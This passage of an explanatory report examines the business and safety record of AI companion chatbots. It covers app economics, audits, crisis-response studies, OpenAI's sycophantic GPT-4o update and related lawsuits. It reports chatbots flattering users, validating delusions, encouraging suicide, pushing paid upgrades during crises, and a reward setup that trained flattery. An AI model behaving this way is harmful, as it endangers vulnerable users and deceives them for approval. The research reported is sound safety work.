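The gap is probably wider for sexual apps. Both stores ban pornography, so the most explicit services run on the web. Qian and colleagues found 49 romantic or sexual sites among the 110 companion platforms they studied in early 2025. These sites had about 29 million visitors a month, but the researchers could find revenue figures for only about 4% of the companies behind them. Even apps that do well in the stores are growing on the web. The number of people who used Zeta only through its website rose 87% in the year to early 2026, according to Sensor Tower data reported by DigitalToday.

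Data firms disagree on which apps earn the most. Sensor Tower ranked PolyBuzz and Chai above Zeta in the first quarter of 2026, while Insightrackr, which also estimates advertising income, ranked Character.AI and Emochi highest in April.

### Cheap to build, expensive to promote

Noé Campo built Seewa AI alone in three weeks and launched it in March 2026. When he spoke to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the app had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. At his prices of $12.49 and $24.99, that means between four and eight subscribers.

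One person can build a companion chatbot app because the most expensive part, the language model, already exists. The companion service Chub AI told Australia's regulator, eSafety, that it ran entirely on models other people had adapted and shared. Two-thirds of the models behind Nomi, a companion app with seven staff, were unmodified commercial models. Minh Luong's OpenCharacter let users connect their own models, including some without safety guardrails.

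Finding users is harder. Luong told the Bureau he got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a handful of TikTok influencers. Dennis Colley, who launched the platform HereHaven in January 2026, openly tried to attract people leaving Character.AI and described his core users as "16 to 25, give or take". So some of the teenagers whom Character.AI excluded had another platform to go to.

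Companies with more money buy advertisements. Linky, which earned $700,000 from in-app purchases in one month, advertised on Meta's platforms that users could build a girlfriend who looked like "a friend, colleague, or ex", according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. *June 2026*, an Insightrackr ranking (Rey, 2026), reports that MingloTalk's downloads more than tripled that month as its advertising increased sharply. One ad network, AppLovin, supplied 88% of the ad traffic that Insightrackr tracked. The ads showed attentive male characters with lines such as "Still up working?"

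This kind of growth can fade quickly. Dootchi was the most downloaded app in Insightrackr's April ranking, and its revenue doubled that month (Jacky, 2026, *April 2026*). In June, its revenue fell by 35% and Sea Soul's fell by 83%, and 13 of the 15 top-earning apps made less than in May. But the estimates may exaggerate these swings. They show Character.AI's revenue falling by 39% in June, yet the company told the bankruptcy court that August was its best month ever.

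Advertising also brings in many users who will never pay. Dear Chat got most of its June downloads from Pakistan, Bangladesh and Indonesia, but the United States brought in the most revenue. To help a user in Bangladesh who mentions suicide, the company would need a classifier that understands Bengali and the number of a local crisis line, and it would be paying for both to serve people who bring in very little revenue.

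Few of these apps have a brand worth protecting. According to PPC Land, Deepsee.io's study found 138 companion apps on Google Play whose technical identifiers began with the same few generic prefixes, such as "com.ai". An app called "CrushAI Chat, AI Girlfriend" had the identifier of a QR-code scanner. If an app like this gets a bad reputation, its developer can release another under a new name.

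### The arithmetic of a short life

A company that expects its app to stop earning soon has little reason to buy protection that pays off slowly. Suppose a safety measure costs $20,000 to build and then saves $2,000 a month, because fewer users cancel or ask for refunds. The total it can expect to save is:

expected saving = monthly saving ÷ chance that the app fails each month

This applies the lifetime value formula to the app instead of the user. If the app has a 5% chance of failing each month, it lasts 20 months on average and the measure saves $40,000. If the chance is 20%, the app lasts five months on average and the measure saves $10,000, half of what it cost.

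Lawsuits take even longer. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI eight months after her son's death and settled 23 months after it. An app with a 20% monthly chance of failure has a 17% chance of surviving eight months and less than a 1% chance of surviving 23. If the monthly chance of failure is 5%, those chances are 66% and 31%. The owner of the app with the 20% failure rate can therefore ignore most of what a lawsuit might cost. A family can still sue a company that has closed its app, but the company may have no money left to pay them.

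The lifespan of these apps is hard to estimate. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, collected 881 store listings in October 2025 by searching for AI companions, girlfriends and boyfriends. By the time they had sorted the listings, apparently within weeks, 31 had disappeared. If 31 disappeared in a month, then at that rate the average listing lasts more than two years. But a listing can stay in the store long after its developer has stopped advertising or updating it, so an app probably earns money for less time than it is listed.

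Some apps succeed late. Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation game with AI characters, launched in early 2024 and was earning about $91,000 a month in November 2025. In the 30 days to November 28, 2026, it took in $3 million, according to Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026). A developer who hopes for late success has a reason to keep the app out of trouble, but few developers can count on it.

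Owners can also get out by selling the app. Luong sold OpenCharacter, which by his account has 100,000 users, to an undisclosed buyer. He told the Bureau that what he saw in the chat logs was "quite disturbing" and that he couldn't imagine working on the app for years. An owner who plans to sell has much more reason to care about how many users the app has on the day of the sale than about what happens to them afterwards.

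### What audits found

Brigham and colleagues identified 489 companion apps and tried 30 of them in December 2025. They chose the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remaining 90%. This makes their study a useful test of whether larger apps have better protections.

| Number of apps | Ten most reviewed | Rest of the top tenth | Remaining 90% |
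|---|---|---|---|
| Rated for adults, but didn't ask users' age in the app | 0 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 8 |
| Showed a notice that the content came from AI | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Offered parental controls | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Named a crisis service in the terms of service | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The groups are small, and the researchers found working terms of service for only eight, five and five apps in the three groups. Still, the most popular apps did better on every measure, as one would expect if safety has fixed costs that a large company can spread over more users.

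Their protections weren't strong, however. Only Character.AI and Jupi AI offered an age check by an outside company, and both made it optional. When the researchers wrote "im depressed", they saw no response from any app other than the character's reply. They avoided mentioning suicide or self-harm, so the test doesn't show what the apps would do in an emergency.

eSafety asked about emergencies directly. Chub AI did not look for self-harm in users' messages at all. Nomi did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm, and argued that a well-trained model learns to respond with empathy by itself. Neither company had anyone dedicated to safety, though Nomi said its seven staff spent some time on it.

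Nomi and Chub AI were also weak at preventing sexual material involving children. Nomi checked the output of only half its models for new material of this kind, and a user who repeatedly asked for it got a seven-day suspension. Chub AI didn't check any model's output and instead relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

A lack of money can't explain all the differences between companies. Nomi and Chub AI both said they permanently suspended or banned users they found to be under age, which the much richer Chai did not do. The smallest companies are also not always the most manipulative. Rauh and colleagues recorded 50 cases of misleading information or skewed choices in Replika's design, against 31 to 37 in each of the other four apps they examined. Those counts depend partly on the researchers' judgment, but they don't support the idea that an established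 company designs its app more honestly.

### Who can read the chats

Seewa AI tells users that "All conversations are encrypted" and that what they say stays between them and their companion. Campo showed the Bureau that he could read every conversation, and admitted he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible. His system had tagged about a third of the photos users uploaded as intimate.

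A chatbot company can't easily hide messages from its own servers, which have to process them to produce a reply, but it can restrict which people see them and tell users the truth. Campo instead used the chats for marketing. If a subscriber or free user stopped replying for several days, an automated system emailed them a message based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

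Some apps lack even basic security. Three of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tried declared on Google Play that they did not encrypt data on its way to the company. None of the three was among the ten most reviewed. Such encryption is standard and costs almost nothing, so inattention explains its absence better than a lack of money does. Companies are more thorough when writing policies that benefit themselves. Qian and colleagues found that 14 of 16 popular platforms claimed broad rights over what users wrote or uploaded.

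### App stores, model suppliers and payment companies

Regulators may never contact a small developer, but the companies it depends on can set conditions. Apple and Google can remove its app from their stores. As with Talkie, they have acted after outsiders checked the apps. After receiving the findings in Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, Apple removed 15 "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and Google removed seven.

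Age ratings are a weaker control, because they rely on what developers declare. Deepsee.io found 306 companion apps in both stores, of which 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple. Only four had the stricter rating on Google Play. A Google spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings in its store. A developer can therefore get a teenage rating for a romantic app without anyone at Google deciding it was suitable.

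Companies that supply or host models can filter what passes through them. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models and checked users' messages before the model replied. But suppliers don't always initiate moderation. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* mentions a developer who used xAI's Grok to generate images and promised the Tech Transparency Project stricter moderation after learning what it could produce. There is no sign that xAI had demanded this. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no model supplier overseeing it.

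Payment companies could have more influence over web apps, which don't need an app store's approval but usually need to accept cards. A processor that refuses to handle payments for sexual content can cut off most of a site's income. Processors set their terms in private contracts, so it is hard to know how often they have made a romantic chatbot company change its product.

Moving to the web also makes it easier to avoid national rules. Chub AI said it had blocked explicit characters for Australian users from July 2025. Some users who searched for restricted characters saw a notice that the law limited some content in their country, along with the words "Please use a VPN" (software that hides a user's location). On October 1, while eSafety was pressing it about child safety, Chub AI blocked Australia altogether. A company with no staff or offices in a country can leave it at little cost.

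Companies that comply with age-check rules can lose customers to those that don't. Traffic fell sharply at many pornography sites that introduced age checks in Britain, while some sites without checks became more popular, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the roleplay app AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would drive users away from chatbots.

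### Restraint and the freedom to buy

Fancsiki has nevertheless accepted some limits. He and his wife read flagged conversations, and they raised the app's minimum age from 13 to 16. They also require every character to be presented as at least 16, which is still low for roleplay. Nomi doesn't let users share characters or upload photos to copy someone's likeness, and it says it held back models that failed its self-harm tests. Jupi AI promises not to train on users' data, though it warns that its model suppliers might. EVA AI, a romantic app, has hired an "AI Companionship Therapist", according to TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong*. The hire was also good publicity, but few small companies pay for anything similar.

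Many adults say these products are good for them. Brigham and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, in which 25.4% of the posts studied reported a net benefit and 3.0% described harm. People who have given up on AI partners are less likely to post there, so the true balance is probably less favorable. The Bureau describes a survey of British 18- to 24-year-olds in which 17% said they had felt dependent on an AI companion.

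One can argue that adults should be free to buy romantic or sexual chat, as they can buy erotic novels or pornography, even if some users become dependent. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, includes user choice and autonomy among its principles for chatbot laws. Freedom of choice is a good argument against banning sexual content for adults, but it doesn't excuse a false promise of encryption, because people can't freely accept a risk that the company has hidden from them.

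Age checks are the harder case because protecting children this way puts adults' privacy at risk. A user may reasonably not want to send an identity document to a one-person company that also stores their sexual conversations. Brigham and colleagues warn that outside age-check services can expose users' biometric data and identity documents together, and point to past data breaches. An app store can keep such data away from small developers by checking age itself and telling them only whether the user is an adult. In February 2026 Apple announced stricter age checks for downloading apps rated 18+ in Australia. These checks save small developers the cost of building their own, but they don't cover websites, or apps that developers have declared suitable for children.

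## ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok: whether larger companies do better

If companion apps treat vulnerable users badly because the companies behind them lack money or depend on users' attachment, chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI should do better. They mostly did in tests that presented the same crisis to both kinds of chatbot. The main exception was xAI's Grok, which did about as badly as Character.AI and Replika in the largest of these tests.

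### The same crisis put to both kinds of chatbot

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, including 15 companions and ten general assistants. One researcher played a teenager in three situations (suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use), using the same prompts with each chatbot. Two pediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

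| Share of conversations | Companion apps (45) | General assistants (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Top rating for clinical appropriateness | 22% | 83% |
| Top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Recognized that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Named a specific source of help | 11% | 73% |

The empathy scores are the most surprising, since empathy is roughly what companion apps sell.

Each chatbot had only one conversation per situation, so a bad reply may not have been typical of it. The gaps are wide enough that this probably doesn't matter for the averages. A bigger problem is that the median assistant had 152 million visits a month and the median companion 1.8 million, so the study compares large services with small ones as much as assistants with companions. Brewster also told Science News, in *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, that the team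 hadn't compared the chatbots with real clinicians, so it's hard to say how good even the better replies were.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, avoid the problem of size by testing two of the best-known companion apps. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, wrote six characters, from a teenage girl to an elderly person, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. A language model played these characters in 960 conversations of 20 turns each, using the chatbots' public interfaces. A second model marked every harmful behavior in the replies, such as agreeing that things are hopeless or discouraging contact with other people.

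| | Average harmful behaviors per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 12.0–17.4 | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10–23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10–23% |

(The last two models share a range, and Gemini's average is a calculation from the group's overall figure.)

The general assistants averaged 5.0 harmful behaviors, compared with 15.1 for the companion apps. Without Grok, the assistants' average would have been about 2.7. When the user was planning suicide, the companion apps also glorified it or helped the user move towards it more often than the assistants did. The companion apps did this much less when the user only had suicidal thoughts.

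These numbers should be discounted a little. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the scoring and might favor the closely related GPT-5.5, though it gave Claude the better score. Six experts approved the definitions it used but didn't check its individual decisions. The researchers chose one of the three Character.AI characters, a "Bully Cheerleader", for its hostility, but the harmful group also included a "Best Friend", a "Therapist" and Replika. Even the safest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude, showed at least one harmful behavior in almost half of their conversations.

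Other tests show a smaller gap. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) ran 369 therapy sessions between simulated patients with alcohol problems and six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and a Character.AI character. It checked whether the agent assessed the risk in a crisis, calmed the patient, recommended emergency services and asked for a human to step in. ChatGPT and Gemini assessed the risk more often than Character.AI, but the three differed little in the later steps.

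Companion apps seem to cause harm partly by agreeing with users too readily. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), 35.7% of Character.AI's replies to simulated users were harmful. The worst results came when the chatbot warmly mirrored a user who had said they intended to do something dangerous. According to the study, the harm often came from unqualified emotional support rather than hostility.

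Sales prompts can make it worse. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* found that a "psychologist" on Chai suggested upgrading to a paid tier to discuss suicidal thoughts further. Replika also suggested an upgrade after the simulated user mentioned such thoughts. Neither company is likely to have planned this, but neither reliably stopped upgrade offers from appearing at such moments. In the same study, Snapchat's My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology, always recognized that the user needed more help. Earlier studies had found that other chatbots built on ChatGPT often missed this, so safety depends on the company that builds the product as well as the one that trains the model.

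The assistants do best when a user is explicit. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that replies to direct statements from simulated teenagers have clearly improved, but that chatbots still had trouble recognizing risk in other tests. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all missed "breadcrumbs", signs of a mental health crisis spread over a conversation. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes a newer problem, which is that chatbots increasingly combine help and harm in the same reply, such as by recommending support and then supplying the suicide-related writing the user had asked for. That reply would count as a success in a study that only measures referrals to a hotline.

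### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's best-documented failure with emotional users was a routine update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the cause of the sycophancy. During one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

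An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user announces that she will quit her job tonight after one bad meeting. A measured reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected approval, while a cheering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total score, the measured reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If approval makes up half, the cheering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. A company can therefore train a chatbot to flatter people without intending to, by giving their approval too much weight.

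Chai trained its reward models on whether users kept talking, and Luka trained Replika on users' reactions to individual replies. OpenAI ran into a similar problem before it had advertising, when its consumer income came from subscriptions. So trying to please users can distort a chatbot even at a company that gains nothing directly from longer conversations.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when trial users prefer the new version.

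Keeping that promise could cost OpenAI money, because it means giving up a model that people like. None of the companion companies appears to have made a similar promise. Withdrawing the update was cheap, since OpenAI only had to switch back to the previous version. The company took three days to begin the withdrawal, which followed a good deal of public ridicule but didn't require a lawsuit.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

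In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had grown attached to the model, and that OpenAI restored it only for subscribers. In its announcement of the retirement (2026), OpenAI said it had done so because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

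Luka had done much the same for Replika's existing users in 2023, but it took weeks. Both companies listened to paying customers who missed something that carried a risk. OpenAI reported later that August that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. So for about six months, OpenAI offered subscribers a model that, by its own measurements, handled these emergencies worse.

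OpenAI reduced that risk by moving some conversations to other models. In September it said it was beginning to send conversations showing signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Such models usually use more computing power per reply, so the change was an investment in safety.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 15 days after announcing that it would. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. But only paying users could choose it, so the share among them was higher. If one user in 20 paid (an assumption), it would be 2%. With over 900 million weekly users, 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

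Even so, losing all of them would barely have reduced OpenAI's revenue. Most of Replika's subscribers, by contrast, were in romantic relationships with their companions when Luka changed them. OpenAI also gave more notice than Luka and first added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models. Those settings probably made the change easier for some users, but they also preserved in the newer models some of what had attached people to GPT-4o.

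### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures that companion companies have rarely, if ever, published. The figures include the share of users who show signs of a crisis and how often the model responded as OpenAI wanted in deliberately difficult test conversations.

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Desired responses, August 2025 model | Desired responses, October 2025 model |
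|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |

In February 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly audience at more than 900 million people (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). If the rates had stayed the same, about 1.35 million of them showed signs of suicidal planning each week, and about as many showed signs of heightened attachment (the groups overlap). Each group was about 7% of the size of Character.AI's monthly audience if that audience was 20 million, or 11% if it was 12 million. A company that offers companionship as a sideline can therefore have far more vulnerable users than one that sells only companionship.

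OpenAI warns that these conversations are rare and hard to detect, so a small change in method could move the estimates a lot. The attachment figure covers only signs of an unhealthy pattern, such as neglecting other relationships, so it doesn't count everyone who talks to ChatGPT for company.

On the attachment test, the rate of unwanted responses fell from 50% to 3% in about two months. OpenAI had not previously included emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models. A problem fixed this quickly can't have been very hard technically, so the earlier rate was most likely high because nobody had made reducing it a priority.

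But OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of a good response, and a company that trains towards its own test will do well on it. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer unwanted responses on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

More than 170 clinicians worked on the project by writing model replies, rating real ones or giving advice. OpenAI didn't publish the project's cost or how many employees worked on it, so a proper comparison with companion companies is impossible. Chai told Australia's regulator that it had 6.5 people on trust and safety, and Character.AI reported 37. Relative to its audience, OpenAI's effort might be the smallest of the three, with one clinician for every five million weekly users. Character.AI had one safety worker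 for every 300,000 to 500,000 monthly users. The jobs differ too much for these ratios to mean much, but they do show the advantage of size, because once clinicians have helped to improve a model, the improvement reaches the next 100 million users at almost no extra cost.

Some of these protections don't seem to annoy ordinary users either. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognize a risk that becomes clear only over time, and found no meaningful difference in how much users liked its replies in everyday chats. Chai's results with its safety filter were similarly encouraging. The fear of losing users looks exaggerated for measures that act only in rare dangerous conversations.

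### Advertising, age checks and sexual content

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free version and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and not to show ads to users who were, or seemed to be, under 18. But advertisers can pay OpenAI per view or click, and longer use creates more chances for both, so OpenAI still has some incentive to increase time spent.

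OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, bar ads from conversations that show an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, a suicide crisis, grief or loneliness. A lonely user's long chat should therefore earn OpenAI no ad revenue, though it still costs money to run. Adult companion apps can't advertise on ChatGPT.

If the rules work, OpenAI doesn't earn ad money directly from the kind of conversations that companion apps depend on. It can still earn money from the people who have them, because a user may come back to talk about a breakup and see an ad the next morning while asking for a recipe. OpenAI relies mostly on software to decide which conversations can carry ads, and it hasn't said how often the software is wrong. GPT-5.5 did well in the tests by Liao and colleagues in mid-2026, months after OpenAI had planned to begin showing ads, so advertising hadn't obviously made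 the model worse by then.

OpenAI identifies minors partly by predicting users' ages from the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how often they use it and how old the account is, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can send a selfie or identity document to Persona, the firm Character.AI also uses. Since August 18, 2026, OpenAI has put an account into the mode described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* if the system predicts that the owner is a minor or the owner gives an age of 13 to 17.

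Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after that launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. The teen mode refused explicit sexual roleplay, but ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. When testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders from more than a dozen new accounts, parents got no alert; alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Accounts registered as adult never moved to the teen mode during many days of testing, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

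That last failure resembles one that Italy's regulator found in Replika's age checks. It is harder to excuse at OpenAI, which has the money to fix it. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. This might explain the missing alerts, but not why ChatGPT kept treating a self-declared 13-year-old as an adult. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, which if anything should have made its verdict more favorable.

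OpenAI was eventually more cautious about sexual content. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults that December, but OpenAI delayed the plan twice and shelved it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Age prediction was wrong about one time in ten. Advisers feared unhealthy attachments, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". As of September 2026 the feature had no release date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

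The investors' objection wouldn't make sense at a romantic chatbot company, where sexual content may bring in most of the revenue. OpenAI could give up sexual content because it had plenty of other things to sell.

### Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. He died two weeks before the over-flattering update to GPT-4o, so that update can't have played a part. In its November court response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, accused him of misusing it in breach of its terms, and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

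Both counts could be right. A chatbot that discusses suicide methods in one message has failed, no matter how often it recommends a helpline in others. Around the time of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, which people in Raine's position tend to have.

OpenAI announced safety measures as soon after the Raines' lawsuit as Character.AI had after Megan Garcia's. A week after the Raines sued, it published a 120-day plan that covered teenagers and people in crisis, and it introduced parental controls that September. It said the work was already under way, which Character.AI could also have said. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get a notification if the teenager seems to be in danger. In February 2026, OpenAI said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for the same purpose. China's rules require companion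 apps to collect an emergency contact, whereas OpenAI lets users choose whether to name one.

In March 2026, The Next Web counted at least eight suits over users' deaths. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits of various kinds were pending against OpenAI by June. A California court has combined some of the mental health cases into one proceeding. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court, and says it will handle the cases with care and respect for those involved.

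On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state argues that the chatbot is unsafe as a product, and blames it for some users' suicides and for playing a part in mass shootings. Florida wants to hold Altman personally responsible, like Kentucky in its case against Character.AI's founders. The penalties could run into billions of dollars, which OpenAI is much better able to pay than Character.AI was. Steven Shavell argues that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause, so by his reasoning OpenAI should be more careful. A financial document for investors from March 2026 gives some sign of this, since it listed lawsuits against OpenAI among the main risks to the business.

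### Meta's rules and xAI's companions

Meta has more money than any companion company and has spent years answering complaints about children's safety on Instagram. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of rules for what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but barred them from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

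Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages on romance with children a mistake and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

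Meta probably wrote those rules because it wanted its characters to bring people back to Instagram and thought strict rules would make that harder. Confirming this would take internal messages about the drafting. A shortage of staff or inattention can't explain the rules, because several departments had read them, though inattention seems the best explanation for some of the failures at Replika and the small apps. Correcting the rules seems to have cost Meta little, but it did so only when a reporter called.

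xAI went further and made attachment a selling point. In 2025 it added a companion mode to Grok, with characters that include Ani, which Fortune (2025) describes as "a highly sexualized anime persona". Its protections for these characters are less well documented than OpenAI's. Grok has a Kids Mode, but Common Sense Media reported in January 2026 that it often failed to block harmful content and that teenagers could get into romantic roleplay with the companions.

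But Grok did poorly in the crisis tests even without a companion character like Ani. When Liao and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 as an ordinary assistant, it produced as many harmful behaviors per conversation as the best companion configuration. In another study, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London had five leading models talk to a simulated patient with delusions. Grok encouraged the patient's suicide and described it as "readiness", while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognized the warning signs, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*.

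Size alone is not enough to make a chatbot safe. xAI can afford to train a leading model, so it can also afford to teach that model how to respond to suicidal users. But it has promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and training a model to refuse less and agree more may well make it respond worse to users in crisis, even if nobody at the company intended that.

### Google and Anthropic

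Google, which along with Meta is the richest of the five companies, ranked in the middle. It had earlier been cautious with its LaMDA chatbot, but Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about twice as many harmful behaviors as GPT-5.5 in tests by Liao and colleagues. Their paper also mentions a lawsuit alleging that Gemini drove a man to suicide. In one of Common Sense Media's 2025 tests, a simulated user said she had built a crystal ball that sent messages only to her. Gemini called this "a unique and profound ability", according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

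Anthropic's Claude did best or close to best in each comparison that included it. Futurism reports that it was better than the other leading chatbots at picking up scattered warning signs, though Common Sense Media found that it still missed some. Anthropic also bars under-18s from Claude, while OpenAI built a product for them. In a survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 40% of all 9- to 17-year-olds said they had used ChatGPT, so OpenAI would lose a large part of its future audience if it did the same. Anthropic gives up much less by excluding minors because it earns most of its money from businesses and programmers.

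### Money, income or reputation

Money explains some of the gap between large and small companies, since a lone developer like Noé Campo can't hire 170 clinicians. But it doesn't explain the differences among the large companies. Anthropic did better than Google with far fewer resources, and xAI did worst. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, though it had enough money to build one. Wealth lets a company build good protections quickly once it decides to, as OpenAI did that autumn, but doesn't make it decide to.

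A company's source of income fits the results better than its size does. Meta, which earns its money from people's attention, has the worst record on romance, and xAI, which sells companions, has the worst record on crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell help with work and daily tasks, so a user who leaves once the task is done is still a satisfied customer. OpenAI's decisions about erotica and the final retirement of GPT-4o were easier because few of its customers paid for erotica or GPT-4o. But its quick restoration of GPT-4o suggests that even a company that depends little on attached users will give way when those users are paying and angry.

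Reputation may matter just as much as income, and the two are hard to separate. Businesses that buy AI for their staff don't want a supplier in the news over a teenager's death, so the companies that least need users to become attached often have the most to lose from a scandal. Meta's users have stayed through many scandals about children, and a shocking reply from Grok does less damage because Grok is advertised as unrestrained. On this view, the large companies differ more in whether bad publicity drives customers away than in how much money they have.

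Five companies are too few to show whether a company's money and reputation matter more than its product's dependence on attachment. A better test would compare two products from the same company, such as Grok's default assistant with Ani, or Meta AI with the characters on Instagram, so that only the dependence on attachment would differ. Liao and colleagues have published their test conversations and code, so another group could run most of this comparison without any company's help.

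## US companion chatbot laws and the federal inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies to hand over internal records that could show whether they had put engagement ahead of safety. Character Technologies was the only small company and the only one that depended on a companion app, Character.AI. Its closest competitors, Chai, Luka and MiniMax, received no orders, so the FTC can compare it only with far larger companies.

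California and New York each passed a companion chatbot law in 2025 and a stricter one in 2026. Complying with the 2025 laws costs a careful company almost nothing. The 2026 laws restrict some of the ways companion apps make money from children.

### What the FTC asked

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 sets of questions, most of them about the period since January 2022. Each company had 45 days to answer under oath. It had to report its monthly revenue and profit from each companion product, with revenue broken down by source and by users' age group. From those figures, the FTC could calculate how much revenue Character.AI earned from teenagers before the company removed them from open-ended chat.

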